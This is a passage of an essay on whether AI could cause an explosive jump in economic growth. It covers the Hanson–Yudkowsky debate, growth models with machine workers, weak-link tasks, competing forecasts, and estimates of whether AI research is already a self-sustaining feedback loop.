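Even if past jumps needed many conditions at once, a single new factor might be enough to cause another, given everything already in place. The related argument that one factor can't be enough confuses this with the stronger claim that a factor would be enough by itself in any century. The case for AI doesn't need the stronger claim. AI would have been no use in Roman times, for example, because there was no electricity to run it.

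Hanson thinks that, in a sense, humans, farming and industry each resulted from a single underlying innovation, even though earlier innovations, such as language and writing, had prepared the way. On this view, the earlier innovations don't affect the growth rate until the last one arrives. He also thinks AI is the most likely cause of the next jump, so he does not treat the rarity of the three accelerations he counted as a reason to dismiss it.

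If computers were a preparatory step, their failure to raise growth is only weak evidence about AI. People had been writing for five thousand years before industry, and they could not have learned from that whether industry was coming. But one could excuse any failure this way, so a better argument has to identify what limits growth now and explain how AI would remove that limit.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky on the right comparison

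In 2008 Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who wrote for the same blog, debated whether past jumps are a good guide to an AI that can improve itself. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, Yudkowsky (2008) offered the first nuclear reactor as an inexact analogy.

Enrico Fermi's team built that reactor in Chicago in 1942 by stacking layers of graphite and uranium. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, which can split other atoms. The reaction levels off if *k*, the average number of further splits that each split causes, is below 1, and keeps growing if *k* is above 1. Fermi calculated that *k* would reach 1 between the 56th and 57th layers. On the day of the test *k* was 1.0006 and the intensity doubled every two minutes, whereas at 0.9994 it would have levelled off.

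Yudkowsky's best point is that the same process was at work at layers 56 and 57, but nobody without a theory could have learned from the first 56 layers what the next one would do. If AI has so far contributed too little to AI research to sustain its own progress, we would expect the modest growth of the computer age whether the threshold is near or far.

Yudkowsky also interpreted farming differently. He doubted that a hundred times as many people did a hundred times as much useful thinking. He thought farming mattered because settled life led to regular trade, then to records of debts, and so to writing, and because food surpluses supported specialists. If he is right, the size of the economy is a poor measure of what changed, and its past doubling times are a weak basis for predicting what a self-improving AI would do.

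Hanson made his best point in a 2019 interview with AI Impacts, looking back on the debate. He said that a big insight usually needs many small matching insights to make it work, which smooths out progress. The best locomotives, for example, improved in many steps, and even the largest steps were a small part of the total improvement. Similarly, the few most-cited papers in every academic field receive a fairly small share of citations. He therefore doubted that one project could stumble on a discovery and outgrow the rest of the world before anyone could respond. In past jumps, large parts of the world had grown together.

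In the same interview he guessed that human-level AI was at least a century away. Given the progress since then, that looks much too long, but his point about small insights doesn't depend on that guess.

Readers of the 2008 post fairly criticised both sides. One pointed out that Fermi's theory was precise enough to predict the layer at which his pile would go critical, while Yudkowsky had nothing comparable for AI. Yudkowsky had conceded that an AI can't make the same improvement to the same program twice, so no constant *k* would describe its progress. Another reader said that Hanson's model gave numbers, but only by assuming that events that are hard to compare follow a regular pattern.

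Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed less about world growth than their debate suggests. Hanson forecasts that AI will cause a jump in growth, and Yudkowsky expected a faster one that would start in one place. Neither thought the rarity of past accelerations was a reason to expect no change.

### Workers that an economy can build

Growth theory gives a reason for singling out AI that does not depend on what farming and industry had in common. A standard formula for output is

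output = technology × machines^(1/3) × workers^(2/3)

Doubling the number of machines while the number of workers stays the same raises output by only 26%. An economy can use its output to build more machines, but each doubling takes twice as many new machines as the last and raises output by the same 26%. It can't turn output into more workers in the same way, because richer parents have had fewer children.

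Now suppose machines can do everything that workers do. The number of workers is then people plus machine workers, and factories can build as many of the latter as they can afford. Doubling both machines and workers doubles output, so investment no longer runs into diminishing returns. Once machines do nearly all the work,

growth = share of output invested × yearly output per dollar of equipment − yearly wear

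The table assumes that people invest 30% of output and that 10% of equipment wears out each year.

| Yearly output per dollar of equipment | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| $0.40 | 2% |
| $0.50 | 5% |
| $1 | 20% |
| $2 | 50% |

Replacing all human labour therefore does not guarantee explosive growth. If machine workers were expensive, the economy could grow as slowly as it does now. But machine workers could also do research, which would make equipment cheaper and better. Suppose each doubling of the stock of equipment brings enough research to raise output per dollar by a quarter. If we ignore wear, each doubling then takes a fifth less time than the one before. If the first takes ten years, the seventh begins about 37 years after the start and takes 2.6 years. The stock of equipment is then growing 30% a year, and output is growing even faster.

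This is Kremer's loop between people and ideas, except that factories, rather than families, add the workers. In his 2021 report for Coefficient Giving, Tom Davidson argues that the loop ran until family sizes began to fall around 1880, and that AI able to replace workers would restart it. He responds to the objection that he is claiming "this time is different" by agreeing that the economic returns to AI would be unusual, but saying that the mechanism would be old.

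That reply depends on the continuous account of history, which the figures before 1500 neither confirm nor rule out. Davidson's second argument does not. Models that economists built to explain the steady growth of the last century also predict explosive growth if one assumes that machines can replace labour well enough.

### The tasks that machines can't speed up

The argument depends heavily on machines being able to do everything. Suppose that making something involves many tasks, all of them necessary, and that machines do a share *a* of the work *x* times faster than people did. If output was 1 before, it is now

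output = 1 / (a/x + 1 − a)

| Share of work automated | Output if machines are 10 times faster | 1,000 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 100% | 10 | 1,000 | No limit |

Software makes up about 2% of the American economy, so by this formula unlimited free software would make Americans only 2% richer. If machines did 90% of all work instantly, output would rise tenfold and then stop growing, with everyone working on the remaining tenth.

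Economists call the remaining tasks weak links. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (*Journal of Economic Perspectives*, 2026), the Stanford economist Charles Jones thinks it is "distinctly possible" that growth would accelerate if machines could do every task people do. He thinks this would happen only after machines had taken over the vast majority of weak links, so the large gains would come late. A desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive, because somebody still has to decide what to calculate.

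In slides for a talk based on the essay, Jones gives radiologists as another example. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training them. There are more radiologists now, and they earn more, because reading scans is only part of their job. Jones also allows for the pessimistic possibility that AI, like earlier great inventions, will only keep American growth from falling below 2%.

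Growth depends on how fast automation happens as much as on how far it goes. If machines took over 90% of work in ten years, at almost no cost, output would grow 26% a year for that decade. If they took sixty years, it would grow less than 4% a year. In both cases, this growth would stop once output had risen tenfold, so automation would raise the level of output without permanently raising its growth rate.

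For growth to continue, machines must keep taking over a share of the remaining work. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of work by Jones and his Stanford colleague Christopher Tonetti, reports that automation accounts for around half of past economic growth. If American incomes grow 2% a year, automation contributes about 1 percentage point, which in the formula means automating about 1% of the remaining work each year. For automation alone to produce growth of 30% a year, machines would have to take over 23% of the remaining work each year. After ten years, people would be doing 7% of the work they do now.

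The history of automation is a stronger argument against an AI-driven jump in growth than the rarity of past jumps alone. Automation has long been a large part of ordinary growth without accelerating it. To cause a jump, AI would have to automate work many times faster than earlier machines did, and keep doing so when only the hardest tasks were left. That could happen, but a technology only as important as electricity or the computer would not be enough.

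### Six years or a century?

Economic models give very different estimates of how long an acceleration would take. Jones says in his slides that growth "could indeed explode — but slowly!" According to *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), his paper with Tonetti suggests that output will be 4% higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion might be detectable some time after 2100.

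*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple simulation and reaches a very different result. If machines do all software research, and automation reaches just 5% in other sectors, growth in the model becomes infinite within six years. This happens through two feedback loops, in which progress in one field of research helps the others and higher output pays for more research.

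The two results conflict less than they seem to, because they measure from different starting points. The six years begin once software research is fully automated. Jones and Tonetti fit their model to historical data and let automation spread from there, so much of their delay may come before software research reaches that stage. The main disagreement is therefore about how quickly machines will take over tasks. Davidson and colleagues say that bottlenecks do not overturn their result if automation advances fast enough, but Jones doubts that it will.

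People who accept both the loop and the weak links still give quite different odds. In the Coefficient Giving report, Davidson put the chance of developing sufficiently advanced AI by 2100 at more than 30%, and the chance that such AI would bring explosive growth at more than a third. Multiplying these gives more than 10%. He thought bottlenecks probably would not prevent growth of 30% a year, but admitted he had spent very little time on that question.

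Davidson compared his estimate with a survey in which experts expected income per person to grow by an average of 2.1% a year until 2100. All of them were at least 90% confident that the average would stay below 5%. But few specialised in such long-range forecasts. They saw growth rates only for the twentieth century, and nobody asked them about explosive growth or told them how AI might cause it. The survey is therefore weak evidence of what economists would conclude if they considered AI, though it is good evidence of what they expected without doing so.

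In 2023, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed nine objections to the idea of explosive growth from AI, including regulation, physical bottlenecks and slow automation. They found that most were unlikely to be decisive, and concluded that explosive growth was plausible but that high confidence in it was unwarranted. The same year, Besiroglu debated the economist Matt Clancy in the magazine *Asterisk*. Besiroglu thought AI that could do most human work would more likely than not lead to explosive growth, while Clancy thought it fairly unlikely. They disagreed mostly about how hard the last tasks would be to automate.

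### Has the loop started?

Total output shows no sign of a new growth mode. The International Monetary Fund estimates that the world economy grew about 3.3% in 2024, an ordinary rate for recent decades. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives published in 2026, nine in ten said AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

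If AI is going to start a feedback loop, AI research is the likeliest place for it to begin. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite that survey and ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and the supply of computer chips stopped growing. They describe the loop in three steps:

- More research effort produces more efficient algorithms, which need less computing power for the same result. Both have roughly tripled each year, so 1% more effort goes with about 1% more efficiency.
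- More efficient algorithms produce more capable AI. A 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score.
- More capable AI makes researchers more productive. Nobody has measured this step well.

The loop sustains itself if the three effects multiply to more than 1. That requires each extra point on the index to make research at least 15% more productive, because 0.065 × 15 is about 1.

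To estimate the third step, Cunningham and colleagues used a survey in which staff at the AI company Anthropic said its Claude models made them about four times as productive. The models had gained about 16 points since early 2025, when the productivity benefit was close to zero. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, which is below the threshold and corresponds to a *k* of about 0.6 in the reactor analogy. Such a loop would make long-run progress more than twice as fast as outside inputs alone would, but progress would still depend on those inputs growing.

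Staff probably overestimate how much AI helps them. Another survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would mean only 2 to 4% per point. But the 9% is an average, and Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been growing. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last nine points, the loop would already be over the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for its own coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

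The threshold is just as uncertain, because it depends on how fast algorithms have been improving, and Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of that rate. The table shows the results of repeating their calculation with each estimate, keeping everything else the same.

| Estimated gain in algorithmic efficiency per year | Gain in research productivity needed per point |
|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 18% |
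| 3-fold (the figure they use) | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 13% |
| 10-fold | 7% |

With the highest published estimate, the loop would already sustain itself at 9% per point, so the finding that it is still too weak depends on which estimate is used. In a note for METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, two members of the team call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

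Forecasts vary just as widely. In August 2025 experts gave a 20% chance, and experienced forecasters 8%, that the combined growth rate of computing power and algorithmic efficiency would triple by 2029. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI could build its own successor by the end of 2028. He knows the technology well but has a professional interest in its importance.

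### From better AI to a faster economy

World economic growth might not accelerate even if AI progress did. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which raise economic output. AI learns most easily where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics. It could therefore become extremely good at improving its own algorithms while remaining mediocre at nursing or running a building site. Skills might spill over from narrow tasks to broad ones, but nobody knows how far.

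The loop itself could also weaken for any of three reasons, and the acceleration would then be brief rather than self-sustaining. If a piece of software already achieves half of the highest possible efficiency, AI can at most double its speed. If AI improves one necessary part of a system but not another, the second part limits the whole system, as in the formula for tasks. Some algorithms bring large gains only when engineers run them on larger computers, so a shortage of chips or electricity could slow progress even if the research was good.

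Politics could have the same effect. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Davidson argues that the rewards for removing such obstacles would be enormous, and that it could be enough for one country to remove them. But, as with industrial Britain, world growth would hardly rise until that country had become a large part of the world economy.

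### What to watch for

An acceleration caused by AI would be hard to see in world growth at first. Suppose AI companies accounted for 0.1% of world product and tripled their output every year. They would add only 0.2 percentage points to world growth, too little to distinguish from ordinary variation. If they kept tripling and everything else stayed about the same size, they would make up nearly 1% of world product after two years and about 7% after four, when they would be adding some 15 percentage points to growth.

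The AI sector's size therefore matters less than whether it can keep growing as fast while its share of the economy rises, which fast-growing sectors have almost never done. Cunningham and colleagues report that AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, and Anthropic's even faster. But revenue overstates what these companies add to the economy, because they pay other firms for chips and electricity. A better measure would subtract those purchases and track the sector's share of all spending, rather than the amount of computing done.

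Another sign would be that the sector needed less from the rest of the economy, as farming villages needed little from foragers. AI still depends on people to build its power stations and chip factories. If robots began to do much of that work, one of the main limits on its growth would ease.

If machines were replacing workers across the economy, a rising share of income should go to the owners of machines. The Yale economist William Nordhaus looked in economic statistics for early signs of explosive growth and did not find them. In 2021 Davidson took this as a reason to doubt that such growth would come within about twenty years, though he thought the rapid progress of machine learning might be an early sign.

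Finally, growth in world output might speed up before a jump and so provide some warning, as it did before industry but apparently not before farming. If the next jump followed the industrial pattern, in which each doubling took at least a quarter as long as the one before, output would have to double in about ten years before it could double in 2.6 years. That would mean average growth of about 7% a year for a decade, faster than in the 1960s. Because there is only one past case with warning and one apparently without, steady growth today is only moderate evidence that no jump is coming.
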